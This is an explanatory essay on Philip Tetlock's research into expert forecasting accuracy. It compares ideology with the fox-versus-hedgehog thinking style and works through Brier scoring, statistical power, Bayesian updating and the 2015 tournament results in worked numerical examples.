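# What experts believe and how they think as predictors of forecasting accuracy

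## The claim, the study behind it, and how forecasts are scored

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent some twenty years collecting experts' forecasts about politics and economics and checking them against events. He published the results in a book, *Expert Political Judgment*, and summarized the main one in its opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*: "What experts think matters far less than how they think" (Tetlock, 2005). Experts' willingness to entertain contrary ideas and admit mistakes predicted the accuracy of their forecasts better than whether they stood on the left or the right, which predicted little.

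The claim could help people decide whose forecasts to trust when experts disagree. Suppose two specialists with equal credentials study the same country, and one expects collapse while the other expects recovery. Their general views of the world are also in dispute, so most people who choose between them on that basis end up trusting whoever already agrees with them. If reasoning habits predict accuracy, an outsider can use those habits to help decide whom to trust before the dispute is settled.

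Tetlock came to the problem in the 1980s, as the youngest member of a committee whose other members were debating Soviet intentions and American policy. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), his eminent colleagues flatly contradicted one another, and no counterargument changed anyone's mind. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), a summary of a talk by Tetlock, reports that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous fool and conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later fell apart, advisers on both sides explained away their wrong predictions. In 2004, while finishing the book, Tetlock saw supporters of the invasion of Iraq do the same. Some said the missing weapons would still turn up, and others said overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make.

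Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on context, and a forecaster who says only that can never be wrong. This is why experts had to state their forecasts as numbers.

### The study

Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock gathered forecasts from 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They averaged more than twelve years of experience in their specialties. He told the psychology podcast Shrink Rap Radio that the topics included economic growth, inflation, unemployment, which leaders and parties would hold power, and whether countries would stay intact. Most forecasts were for one, three or five years ahead, and each expert answered questions inside and outside their own field.

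A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as less of something, about the same, or more. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's detailed review of the book, gives the example of a country's annual growth, which could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant a probability of 70%.

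Published accounts give different numbers of forecasts. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives some 28,000, the 2014 paper about 29,000, and *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio interview with Tetlock from around the time the book came out, more than 82,000. The larger number most likely counts every probability separately. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* gives it as 82,361 "probability estimates", which at three outcomes per question would be about 27,450 forecasts. On the smaller count, each expert made roughly a hundred forecasts, enough to give a lucky or unlucky streak a fair chance of averaging out.

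Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity before they would take part. They worked alone, with no prize or public ranking, and Collins suspects that they gave many of their answers without much thought. The study therefore shows more about how experts ordinarily forecast than about how well they could have done at their best. This weakens any conclusion about experts in general, but it matters less when comparing one kind of expert with another, since all of them answered under the same conditions.

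The book nonetheless became famous for its verdict on experts in general. Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain that reviewers often made this result sound worse than it was, when the study never showed that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Some experts forecast better than others, and Tetlock wanted to know why. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a reader's summary of the book, he examined the experts' backgrounds, the content of their beliefs, and their styles of reasoning. Background and left-right politics predicted next to nothing, and reasoning style had the strongest link with accuracy.

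### What an expert believes and how an expert reasons

Ideological content is what a forecaster believes about how the world works, such as that free markets make countries rich or that the planet's resources are running out. Cognitive style is how a forecaster usually reasons, whatever the conclusion. It includes whether they are open to evidence against a view they favour, and whether they rely on one theory or many.

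Experts can share a belief but differ in how they think. Suppose two economists both believe in free markets. A government has just sold off its state industries, and they must forecast how fast the economy will be growing in three years, using the three brackets given above. One reasons straight from the principle and assigns 90% to the top bracket, 10% to the middle and 0% to the bottom. The other holds the principle just as sincerely but wonders whether the country's courts can enforce a contract, remembers similar sales that went badly, and assigns 40%, 40% and 20%.

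An ecologist might believe that growth is about to run into the limits of soil, water and fuel, and put 90% on the bottom bracket and nothing on the top. She and the first economist would disagree about nearly everything, but their style of thinking would be the same, because each reasoned from a single idea without asking what would count against it.

You can't tell a forecaster's thinking style from their probabilities alone. Someone who gives a 95% chance to a candidate with a huge lead in the polls may have weighed the evidence carefully.

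Tetlock calls the two ends of the style scale the fox and the hedgehog. He took the names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who sorted writers in his essay on Tolstoy, *The Hedgehog and the Fox* (1953), using a line from the Greek poet Archilochus: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. In Tetlock's use, a hedgehog works within one tradition and confidently extends its central idea to new cases. A fox borrows from several traditions, tolerates contradictions between them and tends to doubt the result. The scale is continuous, and Gardner and Tetlock describe the two groups as overlapping.

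Tetlock says that hedgehogs hold many different ideologies, though a common misreading makes foxes liberals and hedgehogs conservatives. The mistake is easy to make because liberals like to claim open-mindedness for themselves. "There are many different ideological types of hedgehogs", he told Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the university's business school. He listed a libertarian, a socialist, an environmental "doomster" who thinks the apocalypse is near and a "boomster" who expects growth and technology to overcome environmental limits. He told WNYC Studios that a fox will take ideas from liberals or conservatives, and that television producers like to book one entertaining hedgehog from each side and let them fight.

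In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Pundits* (2011), Tetlock says that the positions of big-idea experts were easier to classify, for example as the Keynesian or the free-market prediction. Foxes' conclusions were harder to classify because they drew on a mixture of ideas. A fox need not be a centrist, though, since a person can hold a view far from the middle and still look for evidence against it.

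### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

This kind of scoring measures how much probability an expert gave to what happened and how much to what did not, rather than simply marking the forecast right or wrong. An expert can do well in two separate ways.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If an expert gave 100 events a 70% chance each and about 70 happened, the expert is well calibrated at that level, but if only 50 happened, the expert was overconfident. A single event can't show whether an expert is well calibrated, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when his experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time.

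Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. If ten of twenty governments will fall within the year, a forecaster who gives each a 50% chance of falling is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which ones will fall. Collins calls this type of forecaster the fence sitter. Another forecaster gives ten of the governments an 80% chance of falling, and eight of them fall. She gives the other ten a 20% chance, and two of them fall. She is also perfectly calibrated, and her forecasts show which governments are more likely to fall.

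The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an expert says 80%, the gap is 0.2 and the score 0.04 if the event happens, but the gap is 0.8 and the score 0.64 if it does not. According to Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, on yes-or-no questions a perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

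The table shows the forecasters' scores for the twenty governments. It includes a third forecaster, who picks the same ten as the second but is certain about all of them.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of falling | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence sitter | 50% for all twenty | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Informed and measured | 80% for ten, 20% for ten | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
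| Informed and certain | 100% for ten, 0% for ten | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The columns are connected by a standard identity:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the events, and with a base rate of one half it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and how often the events happened. The third forecaster said 100% for events that happened 80% of the time and 0% for events that happened 20% of the time, so her calibration error is 0.2² = 0.04. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often events happened in each of the forecaster's groups and how often they happened overall. Here the group frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2 and the overall frequency is 0.5, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. The second and third forecasters know the same things about the twenty governments,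 and the third has a worse score only because she is too sure.

Overconfidence on the scale that Tetlock described can erase the scoring advantage an expert's knowledge would give over answering 50% every time. Suppose someone says 90% on ten yes-or-no questions and seven of the events happen. The score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25, the same as for saying 50% throughout. Saying 70% each time would have given a better score of 0.21.

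Brier scores from different studies are not always on the same scale. When the scorer averages over the outcomes, assigning equal probabilities gives about 0.22 with three outcomes and 0.25 with two. Some researchers add up the squared gaps for all outcomes instead of averaging them, which doubles every score on yes-or-no questions. Tetlock's book reports calibration and discrimination for its experts. The Brier score became the official measure later, in the forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011.

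### What "controlling for" means

Tetlock's claim compares how much experts' accuracy depends on what they believe with how much it depends on how they think. These two traits can be correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Controlling for one trait means comparing people who are alike on it to see whether the other still makes a difference.

In an invented example, sixty optimists about economic growth have an average Brier score of 0.20, better than the 0.22 of sixty pessimists, but only because more of the optimists are foxes. Forty of the optimists and twenty of the pessimists are foxes, and the rest are hedgehogs. In both camps, foxes average 0.18 and hedgehogs 0.24, so optimists and pessimists with the same style score the same. Belief does not account for the foxes' advantage, because they are ahead by 0.06 in each camp.

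In practice, researchers usually do this with a statistical model that handles several traits at once, but the logic and its limits are the same. They can hold constant only the traits that somebody measured. Tetlock's original study did measure ideology, theoretical leanings and cognitive style. Researchers also need enough people with each combination of traits. If nearly all the pessimists in a sample are hedgehogs, a comparison of pessimistic foxes with optimistic foxes depends on very few pessimistic foxes, and a statistical model can't make up for the missing data.

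## What experts believed, and how little it predicted

Tetlock began comparing political camps after he saw two of them make wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*, he got the idea for the study in 1984, while on the committee debating Soviet intentions. Liberals expected Reagan's hard line to strengthen the hardliners in Moscow. Conservatives expected the next Soviet leader to be much like the last, because they thought the system promoted only people who would preserve it.

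Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Within five years he had relaxed censorship, signed a treaty with Reagan to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles, and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Neither conservatives nor liberals had expected anything like this, but both could soon explain it. Conservatives said American military pressure had forced the Soviet leadership to reform, while liberals said the failing Soviet economy would have forced reform whoever was president.

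These arguments rarely end, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock gives the example of Reagan's missile-defence plan, nicknamed Star Wars. Admirers think it destabilized the Soviet empire and hastened the end of the cold war, while critics think it wasted billions and could have led to a dangerous escalation.

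LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book of the same title, lists seven defences that Tetlock's experts used when their forecasts failed. They might blame an improbable outside shock, or say the forecast had nearly come true. Here, a conservative could have called Gorbachev a freak accident of Soviet politics, and a liberal could have said that Reagan had brought the world close to war and been lucky.

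In his 2007 talk, Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people draw the same lesson whatever happens. An event supports one theory over another only if that theory made the event more likely than the other did. If each camp would have claimed support from a new hardliner as readily as from a reformer, the reformer's arrival was no evidence for either.

Numerical forecasts would have prevented some of this. Suppose that in 1984 a conservative had given a 5% chance to major Soviet reform within five years, and a liberal had given it 10%. Their Brier scores on that question would have been 0.90 and 0.81, both close to the worst possible score of 1. They could still have argued about what caused the reforms, but neither could have claimed to have predicted them.

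### Three dimensions of belief

Tetlock compared experts on three scales: left versus right in politics, realism versus idealism in international relations, and doomsters versus boomsters on growth and resources. He writes in the opening chapter that experts across these scales disagreed about most aspects of good political judgment, including who had it.

The left-right scale covers familiar disputes about markets and government. The Good Judgment Project's *Survey Results*, a feedback page for participants in the later tournaments, illustrates how researchers measure views on these disputes, though its questionnaire is later than the one in the book. It included a liberal statement in favour of routine government intervention in the economy to make outcomes fairer, and a conservative statement that free markets work well with little intervention. Forecasters described their own views, and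 their answers placed them on a scale from 1 (liberal) to 7 (conservative), with 4 as neutral.

When a government cuts taxes and sells off state firms, we would expect a right-leaning expert to put more probability on fast growth, and a left-leaning expert to put more on rising unemployment. Many questions gave them less reason to differ. *Expert Political judgment*, an online chapter about the study, gives the example of whether a government will lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. A belief in free markets does little to answer that question, though an expert's hopes for one party might affect the answer.

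Realists in international relations believe that states compete for power and that no higher authority can restrain them. Their opponents believe that trade, law and shared institutions do restrain states. Tetlock calls these opponents idealists in his opening chapter, while the Good Judgment Project called them institutionalists. The project's realist item described world politics as a jungle and quoted the Greek historian Thucydides on the strong doing what they will. Its institutionalist item stated that international institutions increasingly constrain what countries do.

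One would expect an institutionalist in the early 1990s to give higher odds than a realist to European governments adopting a common currency, which eleven did in 1999, and a realist to give higher odds to a strong state seizing a weak neighbour, as Iraq did to Kuwait in 1990.

The project's forecasters differed much less on realism than on politics. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, was 0.76 points for realism and 1.56 for left and right. Both averages were close to 3.7, so a score of 6 was about three standard deviations above average for realism but only one and a half for politics. If Tetlock's experts were similar, he had few committed institutionalists to compare with committed realists.

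A score near the middle is also hard to interpret. Someone who strongly agrees with half the liberal items and half the conservative ones can score 4, and so can someone with no strong views.

The doomster-boomster scale measures whether people expect growth to run into limits. According to Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner sum up the doomsters' belief as "We're running out of everything" and the boomsters' as "We can find cost-effective substitutes for everything". *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes the scale more broadly, as a measure of optimism about human potential. The Good Judgment Project's feedback had no such scale. To build one, researchers might ask people how far they agree that food production will fail to keep up with population. Doomsters would likely give higher probabilities to rising commodity prices, shortages and stagnation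 in poor countries.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon bet on this disagreement in 1980. Ehrlich bet that population growth would make five metals more expensive over ten years, after inflation, and Simon bet against him. The prices fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon. But economists later checked every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 62% of the time, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*. The result of the 1980 bet is therefore weak evidence about whether doomsters or boomsters forecast better.

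### How the camps scored

According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an expert's position on the left-right and realist-idealist scales had no statistically significant relation with accuracy. Position on the doomster-boomster scale had a weak but statistically significant relation. A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large, by convention usually less than one time in twenty.

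The summary doesn't include coefficients for the three scales or separate results for calibration and discrimination. It also doesn't specify whether doomsters or boomsters did better. Tetlock doesn't mention the exception in his own short accounts. He reports in the 2007 talk that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists, and Life Itself quotes a similar statement from *Superforecasting*.

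Both versions can be fair if the relation was too weak to matter in practice. The relation could also have been a fluke. If a researcher tests three unrelated traits that have no connection with accuracy, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Tetlock also tested several background traits, including education, experience and access to classified information, which raises the chance further. One weak result among so many tests isn't good evidence that optimism helps or hurts.

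*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes a search for traits that correlate with accuracy. These seem to be raw correlations, which don't hold thinking style constant, though the summary doesn't specify. A raw correlation of zero can hide a real difference. In an invented sample of 60 boomsters and 60 doomsters, where lower scores are better, boomster foxes average 0.18 and boomster hedgehogs 0.24, against 0.20 and 0.26 for the doomsters. Boomsters therefore do better by 0.02 within each style. But only 20 of the boomsters are foxes, compared with 40 of the doomsters, so both camps average 0.22 overall.

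A correlation can also miss a pattern that isn't a straight line. If people at both ends of a scale score badly, the correlation may be close to zero even though belief matters a good deal. In Tetlock's data, moderates did score somewhat better than extremists.

### What equal averages can hide

Tetlock's result is about averages over many countries and topics. Two camps can have the same average while one does far better on some topics and far worse on others.

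Suppose a boomster and a doomster forecast whether each of 100 economies will grow quickly. The boomster gives every economy a 70% chance, and the doomster 30%. In one region 70% of the economies grow quickly, and in the other 30% do. The table shows their Brier scores.

| Questions | Boomster | Doomster |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing region | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Slow-growing region | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| All 100, with 50 from each region | 0.29 | 0.29 |
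| All 100, with 75 from the fast-growing region | 0.25 | 0.33 |

With 50 economies from each region, the two forecasters tie, even though their beliefs put their forecasts 40 percentage points apart on every question. Half of the economies grew quickly, so the boomster was 20 points too high on average and the doomster 20 points too low, which gives both a calibration error of 0.2² = 0.04. Both have zero discrimination because each gave the same number to every economy. The identity from the previous section gives 0.25 + 0.04 − 0 = 0.29 for both.

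In the last row, the forecasters are the same, but more of the economies come from the fast-growing region, and the boomster is clearly ahead. So Tetlock's result depends partly on the questions he asked and on what happened between 1984 and 2003. Those years included the collapse of the Soviet economy and the rapid growth of China's, so an expert who was always optimistic or always pessimistic would have been badly wrong about one of them. In a period when nearly every economy grew, boomsters could have scored better without understanding economies any better.

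Some of Tetlock's experts complained that he had asked the wrong questions or recruited the wrong people. LeCompte reports that Tetlock answered partly by pointing out that the low scorers held a variety of ideologies. This is a good reply to the charge that he stacked the questions against the left or the right, because stacked questions should have put one side clearly ahead. But the questions could still have happened to cancel out a real difference between the two sides.

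On a single topic, one camp can be clearly more accurate. In 2007, Tetlock was asked which experts had been most right about the Iraq war, and he named the regional specialists, who had opposed the invasion. Supporters had expected weapons of mass destruction and little resistance. By then the regional specialists were predicting that Iraq would split into Kurdish, Shia and Sunni areas, but it has remained one country. Being right about the invasion didn't make them right about what came next, and it is even weaker evidence of how well they would forecast an unrelated topic, such as inflation in Brazil.

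Experts' politics may still have shaped their forecasts despite this result. Hedgehogs' forecasts often followed from a recognizable school of thought, and economic forecasters can lean towards predictions that suit their party. If each side's leanings help on some questions and hurt on others, the two sides can still be about equally accurate on average.

### What 284 experts could reveal

When a study finds no significant difference, the difference may be zero or too small for the study to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power depends mainly on the size of the effect and the number of people in the study.

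Tetlock had about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, but a comparison of left and right has at most 284 data points, because each expert has only one position on the left-right scale. Having many forecasts from each expert makes their accuracy scores more reliable.

The table gives the power of a simple correlation test at the 5% significance level. It includes a sample of 743 for comparison, because *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied that many participants in a later tournament. To show what each correlation would mean in practice, the second column gives the chance that an expert picked at random from the better of two equal-sized camps is more accurate than one picked at random from the other.

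| True correlation between belief and accuracy | Chance that the better camp's expert wins | Power with 284 people | Power with 743 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53% | 13% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 39% | 78% |
| 0.15 | 58% | 72% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 61% | 92% | over 99% |

Tetlock's study would very likely have detected a correlation of 0.20 between politics and accuracy, but would probably have missed one of 0.10. These figures assume that all 284 experts entered the analysis and that the questionnaire measured their beliefs perfectly, which no questionnaire does. A standard formula estimates the observed correlation by multiplying the true one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 is a perfect measure. If both reliabilities were 0.7, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.14, and the chance of detecting it would fall from 92% to about 66%.

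Uneven camps also make a gap in accuracy harder to detect. With 142 experts on each side, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. With 40 on one side and 244 on the other, the gap would have to be nearly half a standard deviation for the same chance of detection.

With 284 people, any correlation weaker than about 0.12 fails to reach significance. If Tetlock found a left-right correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, would run from −0.12 to 0.12. At 0.12, the expert from the better camp would beat the other camp's expert 57% of the time. If he found 0.11, also not significant, the interval would reach 0.22, and the better camp's expert could win as often as 62% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore compatible with a modest advantage for one side,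 but much less compatible with the advantage partisans usually claim, in which the other side is nearly always wrong.

These calculations treat the experts as independent, though they were all forecasting the same world. When the Soviet Union collapsed, everyone who had thought it permanent was wrong at once. Recruiting another hundred conservatives in 1984 would have let Tetlock measure more exactly how badly conservatives did on that event, but he needed more events to learn how they would do on others. Mellers and colleagues had more than twice as many people but only 199 events over two years, so their study has the same limitation. The uncertainty about which camp forecasts better is therefore greater than the table suggests.

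The same test did find a relation between accuracy and thinking style, which *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports was significant at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce a relation that strong less than one time in a hundred. The experts' scores therefore varied enough to reveal a real relation, so the weak results for belief can't simply mean that everyone was guessing. But significance levels alone don't show how much more closely accuracy was related to style than to belief. With 284 people, a correlation of 0.16 is significant at the 1% level and one of 0.11 isn't significant at all, though the difference between them is small enough to be chance. The claim that style matters far more than belief depends on the size of the correlation with style.

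## How experts thought, and how much it predicted

Tetlock used a questionnaire to place each expert on the scale from fox to hedgehog. According to Mellers and colleagues, the scale draws on a preference for simple explanations of politics and on need for closure, the psychologists' term for a wish to settle questions quickly and a dislike of ambiguity. Someone with a high need for closure might agree that people who can't make up their minds are annoying. In the later tournaments, the researchers also described Berlin's fox and hedgehog to forecasters and asked which they resembled more when making predictions.

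These questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, and the flattering answers aren't hard to guess. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes how its author took a version of the test knowing that foxes forecast better, tried to correct for that, and scored as a weak hedgehog. Researchers can also judge thinking style from what people write, a method that doesn't depend on how people see themselves.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and statistical models

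*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives scores from Tetlock's book on a measure of overall accuracy, where higher is better and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of recent trends | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of recent trends | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Actual frequency of each outcome over the whole period | 0.00 |
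| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

Foxes were more accurate than a forecast that gave every outcome the same chance, and hedgehogs were less accurate. Collins reports that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. The correlation between thinking style and accuracy was significant at the 1% level, so it must have been at least about 0.15.

But foxes were further behind the statistical models (0.055) than ahead of hedgehogs (0.04). These models predicted each quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. They explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best foxes explained about 20% and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%. Comparing the best foxes with the worst hedgehogs exaggerates the usual difference between a fox and a hedgehog. Even the crude rule that recent trends will continue was more accurate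 than the typical fox.

Someone who wants a forecast of next year's inflation should therefore look for a good model before looking for a forecaster who thinks like a fox. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the introduction to an online debate about expert forecasting, warns that even sophisticated models can work well for years and then fail. Models also need data, and Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, point out that human forecasts are most useful for events with few precedents and that people can sometimes match models even when data exist. Thinking style is most useful for choosing a forecaster when no model is available.

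Tetlock also asked experts for forecasts outside their own fields. Foxes did better in their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs did worse. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs were especially weak on long-range forecasts in their own field, and suggests that the more they knew, the less flexible they became. An expert with one big idea may use extra knowledge mainly to defend it.

### How much a wrong forecast should change an expert's mind

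Foxes might do better because they learn more from their mistakes. Tetlock needed a standard for how much an expert ought to learn from an event, and he used Bayes' rule, which compares how probable the event was under two rival theories:

odds on a theory after the event = odds before × (probability of the event if the theory is true ÷ probability if the rival is true)

The odds on a theory are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% confidence means odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

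Suppose an economist is 80% confident that selling state firms makes economies grow quickly. She thinks a country that has just sold its firms has an 80% chance of fast growth if her theory is true, and a 20% chance if the rival theory is true. Growth turns out to be slow. That was four times as likely under the rival theory, so the odds she gives her own theory should fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 1, and her confidence from 80% to 50%. If growth had been fast, her odds would have risen to 16 to 1 and her confidence to 94%.

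LeCompte and Collins both report that after a failed forecast, foxes changed their confidence by 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%. Only LeCompte gives figures for successful forecasts, after which foxes changed their confidence by 60% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 80%. In some cases, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. In the example, slow growth should lower the economist's confidence by 30 percentage points. She would lower it by about 18 points if she updated like the average fox, and by about 6 if she updated like the average hedgehog.

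Foxes were too slow to change their minds, but about equally slow after good and bad news. Hedgehogs learned far more from success than from failure. The table shows how the economist's confidence would change if her forecasts were alternately wrong and right and she always adjusted it by the average amount for her style.

| Her record so far | Bayes' rule | Fox | Hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts yet | 80% | 80% | 80% |
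| One wrong | 50% | 62% | 74% |
| One wrong, one right | 80% | 77% | 88% |
| Two wrong, two right | 80% | 74% | 93% |

After two wrong forecasts and two right ones, the evidence favours neither theory, so her confidence should be back where it started. But as a hedgehog, she is now 93% sure. An expert could become very confident this way over a long career without ever having a good record.

Bayes' rule allows an expert to keep a well-supported theory after one bad result. If the economist had started at 95% confidence, slow growth would have required her to drop only to 83%. Tetlock compared how much experts changed their beliefs with the change that their own stated beliefs required, so a strong prior belief doesn't excuse a hedgehog who made only a fifth of that change.

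Experts also made excuses for failed predictions, such as an outside shock or a near miss, and so treated the failures as weaker evidence against their theories. Suppose the economist says growth would have been fast without a drought, and decides that slow growth had a 60% chance under her theory all along, instead of 20%. Her odds now fall only to 4 × (0.6 ÷ 0.8) = 3, and her confidence to 75%, close to where the average hedgehog ended up.

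The drought may have been the cause, and some near misses deserve partial credit. But Collins notes that the experts almost never offered their rivals the same excuse. LeCompte reports that partial credit helped hedgehogs narrow the gap, because they had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly generous credit closed it.

Many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. This made learning even harder, because an expert who remembers a 20% forecast as 50% has little reason to feel surprised or to change her theory.

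When making forecasts, few experts, whether foxes or hedgehogs, allowed for the chance that their whole view was wrong. If an economist is 80% confident in a theory, and fast growth has an 80% chance if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false, she should give fast growth a probability of (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68%. Most experts in her position would have said 80%, which is right only if the theory is certain to be true.

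### The 2015 study of 743 forecasters

Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues tested thinking style again in one of the later forecasting tournaments. The 743 participants were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. They made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. They saw their scores during the tournament and could revise a forecast until the question closed.

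These conditions were much better for measuring skill than those in Tetlock's original study. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years, so early success was not just luck.

Before each forecasting season, participants took tests of reasoning and current affairs and answered questionnaires about how they thought. The main measure of thinking style was actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. To measure it, participants rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

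The table shows how strongly each trait or behaviour correlated with accuracy, with signs reversed so that a positive correlation means better forecasts. The share of variation is the square of the correlation. The last column gives the chance that, of two random forecasters, the one who scores higher on the trait is also more accurate, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

| Trait or behaviour | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variation | Chance that the higher scorer is more accurate |
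|---|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 | 24% | 66% |

Actively open-minded thinking predicted accuracy, but it was the weakest of the five predictors. Self-rating as a fox or hedgehog had a correlation of 0.09 with accuracy, with self-described foxes doing better, and need for closure had almost no correlation with it. Of these three measures of thinking style, Mellers and colleagues count only actively open-minded thinking as a significant predictor.

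These results probably understate how much thinking style can matter. The average score for open-mindedness was 5.91 out of 7, and nobody scored below 4, the middle of the scale. The study therefore compared people who rated themselves very open-minded with people who rated themselves moderately open-minded, and the sample may have included few real hedgehogs. The questionnaire was also imprecise. Its reliability was 0.65, and that of the accuracy scores was 0.88. The standard correction for measurement error in both raises the correlation from 0.10 to about 0.13, still well below the uncorrected correlation for intelligence.

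Open-minded people in the sample also tended to be slightly more intelligent and better informed. Open-mindedness scores had an average correlation of about 0.13 with both the intelligence tests and the knowledge tests. Multiplying 0.13 by 0.22 gives 0.03, so intelligence and knowledge could each account for roughly 0.03 of the 0.10 correlation between open-mindedness and accuracy, leaving about 0.04 for open-mindedness itself.

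Mellers and colleagues tested this more formally and got mixed results. Open-mindedness wasn't a significant predictor in a regression that included intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork. In a larger model that also included time spent and the number of revisions, its effect was small but significant (0.07, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). So once the other traits are known, open-mindedness adds little, if anything, to the prediction.

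This study also can't show whether thinking style predicts accuracy better than politics does. The Good Judgment Project asked its forecasters about their political views, but the 2015 article doesn't list political orientation among its measures or report how it related to accuracy. The study supports a modest role for open-mindedness but doesn't retest Tetlock's claim about politics.

### Does open-mindedness cause accuracy?

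Tetlock measured his experts' thinking styles and did not assign them, so something else about foxes, such as working harder on the questions, could explain their better scores. The later tournament gives little support for the effort explanation, because open-mindedness correlated at only 0.05 with both time spent and the number of forecasts per question.

Those low correlations are also a problem for the idea that open-minded people forecast better because they update more. Mellers and colleagues found no significant indirect effect of open-mindedness on accuracy through the number of revisions. When they scored only each person's first forecast on a question, open-minded people still had an advantage, though frequent updaters, as expected, no longer did. This suggests that part of the benefit comes before any updating, perhaps from considering more evidence at the start. It doesn't refute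 Tetlock's explanation, because he measured how far experts moved after being proved wrong, and a person can revise a forecast often but by the wrong amount.

Intelligence is a stronger candidate, since it predicted accuracy twice as well as open-mindedness, and the two overlapped slightly. When Merkle and colleagues, who include Tetlock, looked for quick ways to identify good forecasters, they chose from a set of reasoning and numeracy tests. One of these tests gives people new evidence and measures how well they update on it, which is harder to fake than saying they are open to other opinions.

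Foxes may also have gained by being more cautious. LeCompte reports that experts in general overestimated the probability of change, and that hedgehogs did this more than foxes. Foxes scored 0.015, which was 0.04 higher than hedgehogs. A method that used only the true frequency of each outcome over the whole period scored 0.00, so knowing how often things change could explain more than half of that gap (0.025). The rest suggests that foxes also knew something about which changes would happen and where. LeCompte also reports that hedgehogs still scored lower than foxes when given any reasonable amount of extra credit for bold forecasts that came true.

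Changing how people think and seeing whether their forecasts improve would give better evidence of causation. The tournament came close to this by randomly assigning some forecasters to probability training and some to teams. The training taught people to check how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to avoid wishful thinking, clinging to old beliefs and looking only for confirming evidence. Training improved accuracy, with a correlation of 0.17, and so did teamwork, with a correlation of 0.30.

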